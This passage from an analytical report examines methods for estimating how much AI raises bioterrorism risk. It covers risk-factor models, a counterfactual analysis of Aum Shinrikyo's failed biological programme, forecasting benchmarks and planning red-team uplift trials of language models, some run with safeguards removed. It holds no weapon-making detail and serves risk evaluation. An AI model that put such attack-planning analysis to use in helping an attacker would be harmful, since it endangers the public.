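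This wide spread matters less for the baseline risk than for the effect of AI. Suppose operational success is either 6% or 78% for the two larger groups and stays at 67% for the specialists. Without AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.13% or 0.25%, a fairly small difference because specialists dominate the baseline. With AI, it is 0.45% or 2.9%. The borrowed classes therefore narrow the baseline quite well, but they leave open whether AI multiplies the risk by three or by twelve.

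### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The 20% applies to a typical novice, but the model needs the success rate of novices who have already managed to make a virus. In symbols,

P(laboratory and operations) = P(laboratory) × P(operations | laboratory)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 novices are unusually capable. They have a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 60% chance of succeeding outside it. The other 900 have no chance in the laboratory and a 15% chance outside it. Across the whole group, laboratory success is 1% and operational success is 19.5%, and multiplying these gives about two successful attackers. The correct answer is six, because all ten people who succeed in the laboratory come from the capable group.

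Reviewers of an early draft raised this problem, and Righetti increased the operational figure in response. The report inconsistently gives the increase as 50% in the text, 26% in the detailed tables and 33% in the summary. If success in the laboratory is mostly luck, the figure should hardly increase. One reviewer also doubted that the two skills go together, since a good scientist may be terrible at secrecy.

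Ignoring such links usually makes an estimate too low, and the error grows with the number of steps. Four tasks, each with a 30% failure rate, give a 24% chance of overall success. If an analyst split the same work into eight tasks and kept the failure rate at 30%, the chance would fall to 6%. This is one form of the "multiple-stage fallacy", which Righetti warned reviewers about in their instructions.

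AI can change these links too. In Righetti's scenario, AI also helps attackers plan, which raises their rate of operational success. But the many people who can make a virus only because of AI are less exceptional than the few who could do it alone, which lowers the rate. Righetti assumes that these two effects cancel out, so the rate stays the same.

Skill and intent may also rise together. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate among science graduates, to 10%, the median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only their intent, to one per million, the toll stayed below 33,000. Making both changes together pushed it above 100,000.

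### What the reviewers estimated

Righetti paid the 11 reviewers to read a draft and estimate every factor themselves, which was meant to take about five hours. They could then give an overall judgement that differed from the model's result. The table shows the medians of these judgements.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
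| The six experts alone | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The experts expected AI to triple the risk, while in Righetti's model the risk rises sevenfold. Much of the gap comes from the number of people who could carry out an attack. The experts thought AI would raise that number from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas in the model it rises from 89,000 to 981,000.

This support is weaker than it may seem because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers first, which probably drew their answers towards the model. The medians also don't show how seriously the reviewers disagreed. For several factors, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. A typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths. One reviewer worried that the process would "compound any errors in estimation".

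### Attackers who adapt

The US government had already tried a much more elaborate model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006 and commissioned the National Academies to review it. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results, that the probability models were needlessly complicated, and that the assessment had far more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment modelled terrorists' behaviour. DHS promised to adopt the recommendations that were credible, substantiated and actionable. In its technical response, it objected that some of the criticism concerned the scope of the assessments, which the president had prescribed and which was outside a review of methods.

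Righetti's model avoids the problem of complexity because it has so few factors that a reader can find its inconsistencies with a calculator. The question about behaviour is harder to answer.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism. Unlike a faulty component, an attacker can gather information and compare plans before deciding what to do. Suppose there are two routes to an attack, each with an independent 50% chance of being open. An analyst who assumes the attacker picks one at random will estimate a 50% chance of success. An attacker who can check both routes first fails only if both are closed, so the true chance is 75%. Closing one route also reduces the risk by a smaller proportion than the analyst expects, because the attacker will check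 the other.

The risk analyst Barry Ezell objected that the article repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already described. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he had not refuted any of their technical points. They argued that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know does not solve the problem, and may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. In the example, the attacker's choice depends entirely on which route is open, so an analyst who cannot see which one is open has no sound basis for assigning a probability to the choice.

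The objection is most damaging when a government uses such a model to decide which targets or routes to defend. Righetti asks a narrower question, how much the risk of one kind of attack would rise if AI removed certain obstacles. Adaptation still matters there, because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier. With AI, the hand calculation gives a risk of 0.8% a year if intent stays the same, 1.4% if it doubles among non-specialists, as Righetti assumes, and 6.6% if it rises in every group in proportion to the chance of success in the laboratory. Modelling attackers' decisions explicitly would be more realistic, but it would require assumptions about what they want and know, and the evidence on that is just as limited.

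### Missing routes and missing steps

A model covers only the routes its author thought of and chose to include. Righetti's model leaves out state programmes, anthrax, larger groups and stolen pathogens, and the report describes its result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. In a separate scenario where AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median toll rises from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths a year.

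An estimate of uplift can still be valid if it omits some routes. Suppose the omitted routes add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk and AI does not affect them. The total risk is then 0.47% without AI and 1.7% with it. The difference is still about 1.2 points, but the ratio falls from eight to less than four. If AI does help with the omitted routes, the estimates of both total risk and uplift are too low.

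Leaving out a step makes the estimated risk too high. One reviewer pointed out that making a pathogen is not the same as having a usable weapon, and that state programmes put great effort into turning one into the other. If the model's factors do not fully account for that difficulty, its estimates are too high.

### When the model itself is wrong

The simulated ranges show uncertainty about the inputs, on the assumption that the structure of the model is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg address the possibility that it is not in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

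P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk model gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the model's argument A is sound. Suppose the model puts the risk at 0.17% a year, but there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong and the risk is really 2%. The overall probability is then 0.17% × 0.9 + 2% × 0.1, or about 0.35% a year. This is about twice the model's figure, and more than half of the total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

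Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong can raise the total risk much more than it can lower it. If the risk were zero whenever the model was wrong, the total would fall only to 0.15%. The possibility of error matters more when the calculated risk is lower, because even a small chance of a bad error can outweigh the calculated risk.

Assuming a 10% chance of serious error is not excessive for this kind of work. Reviewers found mathematical mistakes in the government's assessment, and Righetti notes that researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. But the formula does not give the risk if the model is wrong. Someone has to estimate that, usually with even less evidence than they had for the model's inputs. One way is to ask reviewers for an overall judgement, separate from the model's output.

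## Imagining how an attack would have gone with AI help

A reviewer who has to give an overall judgement will often think about real cases. Several groups have tried to make biological weapons and failed, and a reviewer might ask whether they would have succeeded with an AI system. One way to answer this is counterfactual scenario analysis, in which the analyst takes an actual attempt, changes one circumstance and works out what would probably have followed. Unlike a step model, this method keeps the details of the case, such as who the people were, how they worked together and what went wrong.

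### Three questions that sound alike

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, distinguish three kinds of question about an outcome Y and some other event X:

- P(Y): will Y happen?
- P(Y | X): how likely is Y if we observe that X has happened?
- P(Y | do(X)): how likely is Y if someone brings X about?

"Do" means that someone sets X from outside instead of letting it arise in the usual way. To see why this matters, suppose 200 groups each attempt an attack and AI doesn't change anyone's chances. Capable groups succeed 30% of the time and less capable groups 10% of the time, but the capable groups are more likely to use AI.

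| | Use AI | Do not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 80, of which 24 succeed | 20, of which 6 succeed |
| Less capable groups | 20, of which 2 succeed | 80, of which 8 succeed |
| Success rate | 26% | 14% |

If the police learn only that a group uses AI, 26% is the right estimate of its chance of success. But giving AI to all 200 groups, or taking it away from all of them, would leave the overall success rate unchanged at 20%.

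The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose that 80 of the less capable groups now use AI and only 20 of the capable ones do, and that AI doubles the less capable groups' success rate to 20%. The users then succeed 22% of the time and the non-users 26%, so AI appears to lower the chance of success even though it raised it for the less capable groups.

Uplift is a "do" question, about what would happen if people were given AI. Researchers can answer it for laboratory tasks with a randomised trial, because chance determines who works with AI, rather than the participants' ability or ambition. They can't answer it in the same way from records of real attackers, whose ability and ambition may affect whether they use AI. An analyst who looks back at one failed attempt is also asking a "do" question, but already knows how that attempt turned out and often something about why.

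### From a failed attempt to an estimate

The analyst first lists everything that contributed to the attack's failure, then asks whether the AI system would have removed each cause, given what the system could do and what the attackers would have thought to ask. The last step, and the easiest to forget, is to ask what would have stopped the attackers once those causes were removed.

Suppose a group faced three independent obstacles and had a 10% chance of getting past each one, so its chance of success was 0.1%. If AI removes the obstacle that stopped the group, the chance rises to 1%. An analyst who thinks only about that obstacle will conclude that AI would have turned failure into success, even though the group would still have failed 99 times out of 100.

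AI's effects on the obstacles also need to be considered together, because AI can matter even if removing any one obstacle would have changed little. If AI had raised the group's chance of overcoming each of three obstacles from 10% to 30%, its overall chance would have risen from 0.1% to 2.7%. Removing one obstacle entirely would have raised it only to 1%.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The most informative case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive ever discovered outside a government. The group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that year killed 13 people, but its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

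Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest explanation in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed and corresponded with former members, some of them on death row, and found that much of the trouble came from how the group organised itself.

A small circle of leaders did most of the work on the weapons. This kept the work secret, but it also meant the group chose staff from its trusted believers instead of looking for people with the right skills. The head of the biological programme had trained in a different branch of biology, and Danzig and colleagues judged that he knew the relevant work more in theory than in practice. He owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising, and that rank kept the programme going despite its failures. The group's most able chemist, by contrast, had little authority.

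The group also learned little from its mistakes. When a biological attack had no effect, the head of the programme blamed the equipment, others blamed the material, and secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion. Members mostly knew what they had made in the chemical programme, but they never found out for certain in the biological one. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, adds that leaders often exaggerated their progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice.

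The police paid the group remarkably little attention, but even occasional visits and arrests led it to suspend or dismantle its programmes several times.

The study predates chatbots, so it offers no view on what AI would have changed. The table gives one plausible reading.

| Cause of failure | Could AI have removed it? | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy kept out people with the right skills | Partly, by giving advice without a new recruit | Lack of practical skill, and the risk that the AI company would refuse or notice |
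| Nobody could explain the failures | Partly, by giving a second opinion | Unreliable observations on which to base that opinion |
| Rank counted for more than competence | Probably not | A leader who could ignore good advice |
| False progress reports and rushed deadlines | Probably not | Attacks before the group was ready |
| Police attention | Probably not | Interruptions, and eventually arrests |

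On this reading, AI would have weakened two of the five causes and removed none. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, calls the failure of the biological programme "over determined", because if one obstacle had not stopped the group, others probably would have. Good advice on one problem would therefore probably not have changed the outcome.

Another group might fare differently. Bleek thinks Aum struggled as much because of its own bungling as because the task was hard. A lone attacker like the one in Righetti's model would not have to please a founder or compete with rivals, but would also have no colleagues and far less money. Aum's case is better evidence about large, secretive groups with a rigid hierarchy than about attackers in general.

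Danzig and colleagues stress how persistent Aum was. The group abandoned biological weapons and later returned to them, and it changed its approach after failures. An AI system that only sped up each round of trial and error would have allowed more rounds before the arrests of 1995. It could also have changed what the group chose to pursue. Aum eventually substituted chemical weapons for its failed biological ones, and Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into an unproductive field. Better advice might have led the group to switch sooner or not at all. These possibilities have opposite effects on the biological risk, and the historical record doesn't show which is more likely.

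The record is also uncertain. The head of the biological programme never spoke to the researchers. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. In the second edition of their study, Danzig and colleagues changed their conclusion about how far the chemical programme had got. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) noted that nobody has a comprehensive account of what the group did. Any estimate of what AI would have changed depends on knowing why the group failed, and even its members disagreed about that.

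### How could it have been worse?

Insurers often start from events that did happen and ask how they might have been more damaging. For example, they might ask what would have happened if the wind had blown onshore when the tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. *Reimagining History* (2017), a report from the Lloyd's insurance market in London, calls this "downward" counterfactual analysis. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2018) reduces it to two questions: what change in the circumstances could have led to disaster, and how likely was that change? The answers give analysts a list of possible losses for each past event, with a probability for each loss, in addition to the loss that actually occurred.

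One of Woo's examples shows why a lack of precedent can mislead. In December 1994, Algerian terrorists hijacked a passenger jet and planned to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. An informant revealed the plan, and French commandos stormed the plane. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more. Because nothing hit the tower, the aviation industry did not revise its hijacking policy, and the attacks of September 2001 seemed to have no precedent.

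The method can also improve a base rate. The volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later. It had not erupted since 1630, but it had gone through three periods of unrest in the century before 1995. The standard catalogue of eruptions left these periods out. Woo treats them much as nuclear analysts treat precursors and estimates a yearly chance of eruption of about 1%, which implies that roughly a third of such periods would lead to an eruption. Counting only the 1630 eruption would have given about 0.3%.

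Woo applies the same reasoning to terrorist plots. In Western countries since 2001, the estimated chance that the authorities stop a plot by tracing the plotters' contacts rises with the number of people involved.

| People in the plot | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authorities stop it | 26% | 46% | 78% | 95% |

These figures are almost exactly what you would get if each person independently had a 26% chance of giving the plot away. For five people, for example, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.74^5, or 78%. After also allowing for technical failure, Woo estimates that the 2006 plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic aircraft had an 8% chance of success.

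The same table suggests a kind of uplift that no laboratory trial would detect. If AI allowed two people to do the work of five, their chance of escaping detection would rise from 22% to 54%, even if they were no better at any of the tasks. However, Woo's figures cover only contacts between people. A plotter's exchanges with an AI company's system could also reveal the plot, and the table doesn't show how often that would happen.

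Danzig and colleagues also make a downward comparison, concluding that the Tokyo attack would have killed more people if the group, fearing discovery, had not destroyed its better material some months earlier. The group then attacked before it was fully prepared because a police raid seemed imminent.

The method is biased if analysts use it alone, because it considers only how an attack could have gone worse. The Tokyo attack could also have killed fewer people, or nobody. An estimate of the average harm needs both better and worse outcomes, each with its probability. Those probabilities are easiest to find where science can supply them. At one stage in 2004, forecasters gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of staying on course for New Orleans, which it ultimately missed. No comparable record exists for informants, and the figure of 10% for the Eiffel Tower plot is Woo's own judgement.

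### Why imagined attacks can seem too likely

Imagining a scenario in detail can change how likely it seems, even when it provides no new evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

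The effect also appears with rare events. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

The Tokyo attack made a larger one very easy to imagine. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after the attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time. One wrong prediction doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. But they made their predictions when the experiments would lead us to expect them.

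A related error comes from dividing a possibility into cases. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group of students in a 1994 study to estimate how many deaths in the United States are due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler's "support theory" explains this by treating a judged probability as a comparison between descriptions of events:

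judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here, *s* is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. A general description such as "natural causes" brings less evidence to mind than a list of specific diseases does, so it has less support, even though both refer to the same deaths.

Experts make this error about history as well. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been, at various points, to end in greater violence. The specialists gave higher probabilities when they first divided the violent endings into more specific ones. Their probabilities for violent and peaceful endings could then add up to more than 100%.

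An analyst who makes a long list of ways AI could have helped Aum will therefore tend to think success more likely than if they had judged it as a whole, even though each item may be reasonable. A long list of ways the group could still have failed tends to make success seem less likely, as does splitting a single route into too many steps, which is the multiple-stage fallacy described in the previous section.

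Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, even though an invasion was only one way relations could have broken down. An attack scenario with a named group, a motive and a sequence of AI-assisted steps can be convincing in the same way. If it has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a 33% chance of being true.

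People's general outlook also influences their answers. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015) describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think so and liberals did not, and the answers followed ideology closely enough to serve as a measure of it. People with different politics readily agreed that Reagan could have died in the 1981 assassination attempt, but disagreed about what would have followed. Debates about AI may well have the same pattern, because people can easily agree to imagine that Aum had a chatbot in the 1990s but will find it much harder to agree on what the group would have done with it.

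An analyst can easily look for some of these errors by estimating the overall probability before listing any cases, spending as much effort imagining failure as success, and checking that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. To find out whether a counterfactual judgement is right, someone has to see what happens in the world where things went differently.

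### Keeping score in simulated worlds

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS that used computer simulations to study counterfactual claims, because simulations can be rerun and history can't. Intelligence agencies routinely make such claims when they review a failure and conclude that some other method would have prevented it. When the programme began, there was little evidence that these reviews usually led to the right lessons, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. The programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, where researchers could check the answers. IARPA credits it with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no figures for accuracy.

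ForecastBench-Sim, released in June 2026, applies the idea to AI forecasters. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For others, the forecaster gives a range of values. The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, drawn from 11 games.

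To pose a "do" question, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and let the altered game continue. They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine AI models forecast the altered games with and without information about the change, and all nine were more accurate on average with it. The average improvement in score ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

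The models might have been reacting only to the word "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave one model, Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the change of government, the score rose to 0.360, so the content of the condition mattered. But 0.360 is a poor score, since anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. A model can still score poorly after the improvements described above, because they are measured against how its original forecasts would have scored in the altered game.

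The simulations also exposed a weakness in forecasts of bad outcomes. For numerical questions, a model has to give a value that the result should fall below only 10% of the time. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of the results for civilisations' treasuries in the last two periods (turns 240 and 270) fell below that value, so severe losses were about five times as common as the forecasts implied. Real-world tests would take much longer to reveal this kind of error because disasters would have to occur first. However, a one-in-ten outcome is far more common than the events in Righetti's model. The nine main forecasting models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

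How well people can do this task is still unknown. In a pilot study, ten people answered 24 numerical questions. Their combined forecasts scored 0.154 on a measure where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the options. The study was too small to show much about human ability, but it provides no evidence that people can do the task.

Across 30 models, scores on the game's yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on a benchmark of real-world questions. But Lee and colleagues describe the work on interventions as a demonstration. It covers only two changes, and each question has a single outcome, so luck in the game affects the score. They suggest running the game many times from the same starting position to see how often an event happens. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 10% with a frequency instead of a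 single yes or no. They also propose using simulated epidemics, which would be closer to the problem of biological risk.

The harder limitation is that the civilisations in Freeciv follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to adversaries who adapt as people do. Aum changed its weapons, methods and timing in response to failure and to the police, and an analyst would have to predict those decisions to estimate how it would have used AI.

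## What graded attack plans can and cannot show

Another way to study how attackers would use AI is a planning red-team exercise, in which participants are given an attacker's aims, resources and circumstances and write a plan of attack. Some can use an AI model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Nobody carries out the plans. Judges grade them, ideally without knowing who had the model. If the plans written with AI get higher grades, the difference measures uplift in planning.

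### RAND's study of the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two models available in the summer of 2023. Its result is now out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of the method.

Twelve three-person teams each worked on one of four scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, each a different one. Most teams were meant to combine a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

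Four judges graded the biology of each plan and four graded its operations, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first graded alone, then met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and graded again. The viability score is the square root of the product of the two grades. A plan with 3 for both gets 3, but a plan with 5 for operations and 1 for biology gets only 2.2, because a plan can't work if its biology fails, even if its operations are good.

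Plans from the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, and plans from the four teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, so if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest grade called "satisfactory".

Three of the 15 teams were not part of that comparison. All three had a model and worked on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last. The other knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, and it came first. It scored 5.24, while the last-place team scored 1.25 with the same model. After reading the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues credited the winning plan to diligent reading of published research, not to the model. The plan also did not go through the judges'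 meeting, which lowered the other scores by more than 0.5 on average. A cut of that size would have moved it out of first place. Who was on a team seems to have mattered much more than whether it had AI.

### How little twelve teams can detect

The published scores imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is how far chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an increase in the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3.

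Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. An observed difference of that size would just reach statistical significance, so if the true effect had been one point, the study would have missed it about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. With 12 teams, the study would have met that standard only if the true effect was at least about 1.8 points. RAND itself estimates that detecting an effect as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams.

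With four teams in the comparison group, one bad plan can also change the result a lot. One of the four teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. If that plan had scored one point higher, the gap between the groups would have more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.47.

Vaccaro and colleagues would use an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". Researchers first state the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If RAND had set that limit at half a point, its data would not have ruled out a larger effect.

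### Two later exercises

In May 2025, an exercise of this kind contributed to a decision about a real product. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections, called ASL-3, unless the company can show that a model falls well short of significantly helping people with basic technical training obtain and use such weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

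The comparison group scored 25% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the comparison group's score. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company was adding the safeguards without having determined that the model required them.

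That caution was reasonable because the results were weak evidence. Anthropic gives the spread of scores as plus or minus 13 points. If this is a standard deviation and each group had nine members, the 95% range for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the 2.8 bar. The upper bar was also unreachable, because even perfect plans produce a ratio of only 4 when the comparison group scores 25%.

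*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest exercise so far, which tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 participants who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In the biological part, participants had taken at least one relevant course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned for a day with only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. The 67 expert judges didn't know which plans had involved the model.

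Gupta and colleagues set their criteria in advance. They counted the model's help as material only if some measure of plan quality rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria, and the biological plans gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model fell below the thresholds in a repeat test.

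### Is a high grade a workable plan?

The number of participants affects statistical validity (whether the data are strong enough to support the conclusion). Social scientists also distinguish construct validity (whether a score measures what it is meant to), internal validity (whether the model caused the difference between the groups) and external validity (whether the result applies to other people, settings and models).

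Construct validity is the weakest point of graded plans. In Anthropic's trial, the average score with Opus 4 was 63%, yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. Both can be true because this kind of grading gives credit for each step, whereas an attacker needs every step to work. A ten-step plan with nine sound steps and one fatal mistake might score 90% and have no chance of succeeding. Correcting that mistake would add only ten points but matter more than all the earlier improvements. A rise from 25% to 63% could therefore add almost nothing to the risk, while a much smaller rise near the top of the scale could increase it greatly.

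Gupta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also asking judges for probabilities. Some judges were technical experts and others were experts on terrorism, crime or security operations. The table shows the judges' average estimates for plans written or revised with the model, next to the record of past plots that Gupta and colleagues collected to set their thresholds.

| Outcome | Technical judges | Operational judges | Past plots |
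|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical agent released | 11% | 23% | 55% (214 of 387) |
| 100 or more casualties from it | 11% | 19% | 3% (11 of 387) |
| Biological agent released | 7% | 25% | 26% (23 of 89) |
| 100 or more casualties from it | 2.6% | 19.6% | 0% (0 of 89) |

The operational judges put the chance of mass casualties from a biological attack at 19.6%, more than seven times the technical judges' 2.6%. None of the 89 past plots caused 100 casualties. The probability of this record would be a few in a billion if each plot had a 19.6% chance of causing that many, and about 10% if each had a 2.6% chance. Many of those plots were less complete than the graded plans, so this is not a strict test of the judges, but the operational estimates look much too high. For chemical attacks, the technical judges gave release and mass casualties the same probability, as though a release almost guaranteed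 mass casualties, but only about one in 20 past releases caused 100 casualties.

This disagreement affected one of the study's results. Gupta and colleagues set the reliability threshold for biological mass casualties at 4% and compared it with the lower of the two panels' averages, 2.6%. The model would have exceeded the threshold if they had used the average of the two panels, about 11%.

### Did the model make the difference?

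To isolate the model's effect, researchers need a comparison group that differs only in not having the model. RAND assigned its teams at random, which guards against bias, though with so few teams chance could still leave the groups unequal. Most developers' exercises have had no such group at all. When the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, it listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. (OpenAI had run one in 2024, with 100 participants and GPT-4, and found at most a mild benefit.)

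The Amazon exercise was large, but one part of it lacked a proper comparison group. Participants who revised their plans had both the model and four more hours, and no group had the extra hours without the model, so some of any improvement may have come from the extra time. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the AI works alone, to distinguish people who use a model well from people who simply pass on its answers. Neither RAND nor Amazon included this condition, which matters more now that models can do long tasks by themselves.

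Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are in place. One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to ordinary searching. The low scores therefore reflect the model's refusals as well as its knowledge, and the study doesn't show how much the model would have helped if it had answered. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its 2025 trial, which gives a better measure of what the model knows but a worse one of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

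### Are the players like attackers?

The participants are paid researchers, contractors or students playing the role of attackers. They do not risk prison or have to hide their work from colleagues or the police. Some may lack the motivation that keeps a real attacker going for months. Aum Shinrikyo's failures came largely from secrecy, hierarchy and rushed deadlines, and a planning exercise removes most of these.

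The choice of participants also limits which attackers the result applies to. Gupta and colleagues left out people with advanced training, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without AI. But specialists account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model, and a study of students cannot test the model's assumption that AI helps specialists too.

Time limits are harder to interpret. Amazon's participants had six hours for their first plan, and RAND's had up to 80 hours each. Real attackers could spend longer and write better plans, so a short exercise probably underestimates the quality of their plans. But it may also exaggerate uplift, because a tool that saves time helps most when time is short. Someone with six months might find the same information in the literature without a model.

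### Which way the faults point

Such faults do not all bias the result in the same direction, though critics sometimes conclude from them that the exercises show nothing, or even that the danger is imaginary.

| Feature of the exercise | Likely effect on the estimated risk from AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody carries out the plan | Too high | Practical failures never appear |
| The organisers choose the weapon and target | Too high | Participants skip decisions that an attacker could get wrong |
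| No comparison group | Too high | The model gets credit for what people could do without it |
| Safeguards removed | Too high for ordinary users | The public product would refuse some requests |
| Safeguards active | Too low for anyone with an unprotected model | Refusals hide what the model knows |
| Few participants, or very strict statistical tests | Too low | Real effects can fail to reach significance |
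| Only planning is tested | Too low | Help with practical work doesn't count |
| Older models | Too low for current ones | Models have improved since |
| Short deadlines | Either | Plans are worse, but saving time matters more |

When researchers check many measures at once, they often use the correction described earlier, which for 25 measures means each must reach the 0.2% level instead of 5%. This prevents false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can hide real risks, and they recommend reporting the uncorrected results as well. Amazon applied such a correction and also required improvement in both new and revised plans, so a model that helped people only with writing plans from scratch could miss the threshold.

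RAND's study had four of the features that lower the estimate: few teams, active safeguards, early models and no practical work. Its finding of no difference is therefore poor evidence that the models were harmless. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also conclude, more boldly, that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

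### Thresholds for novel weapons

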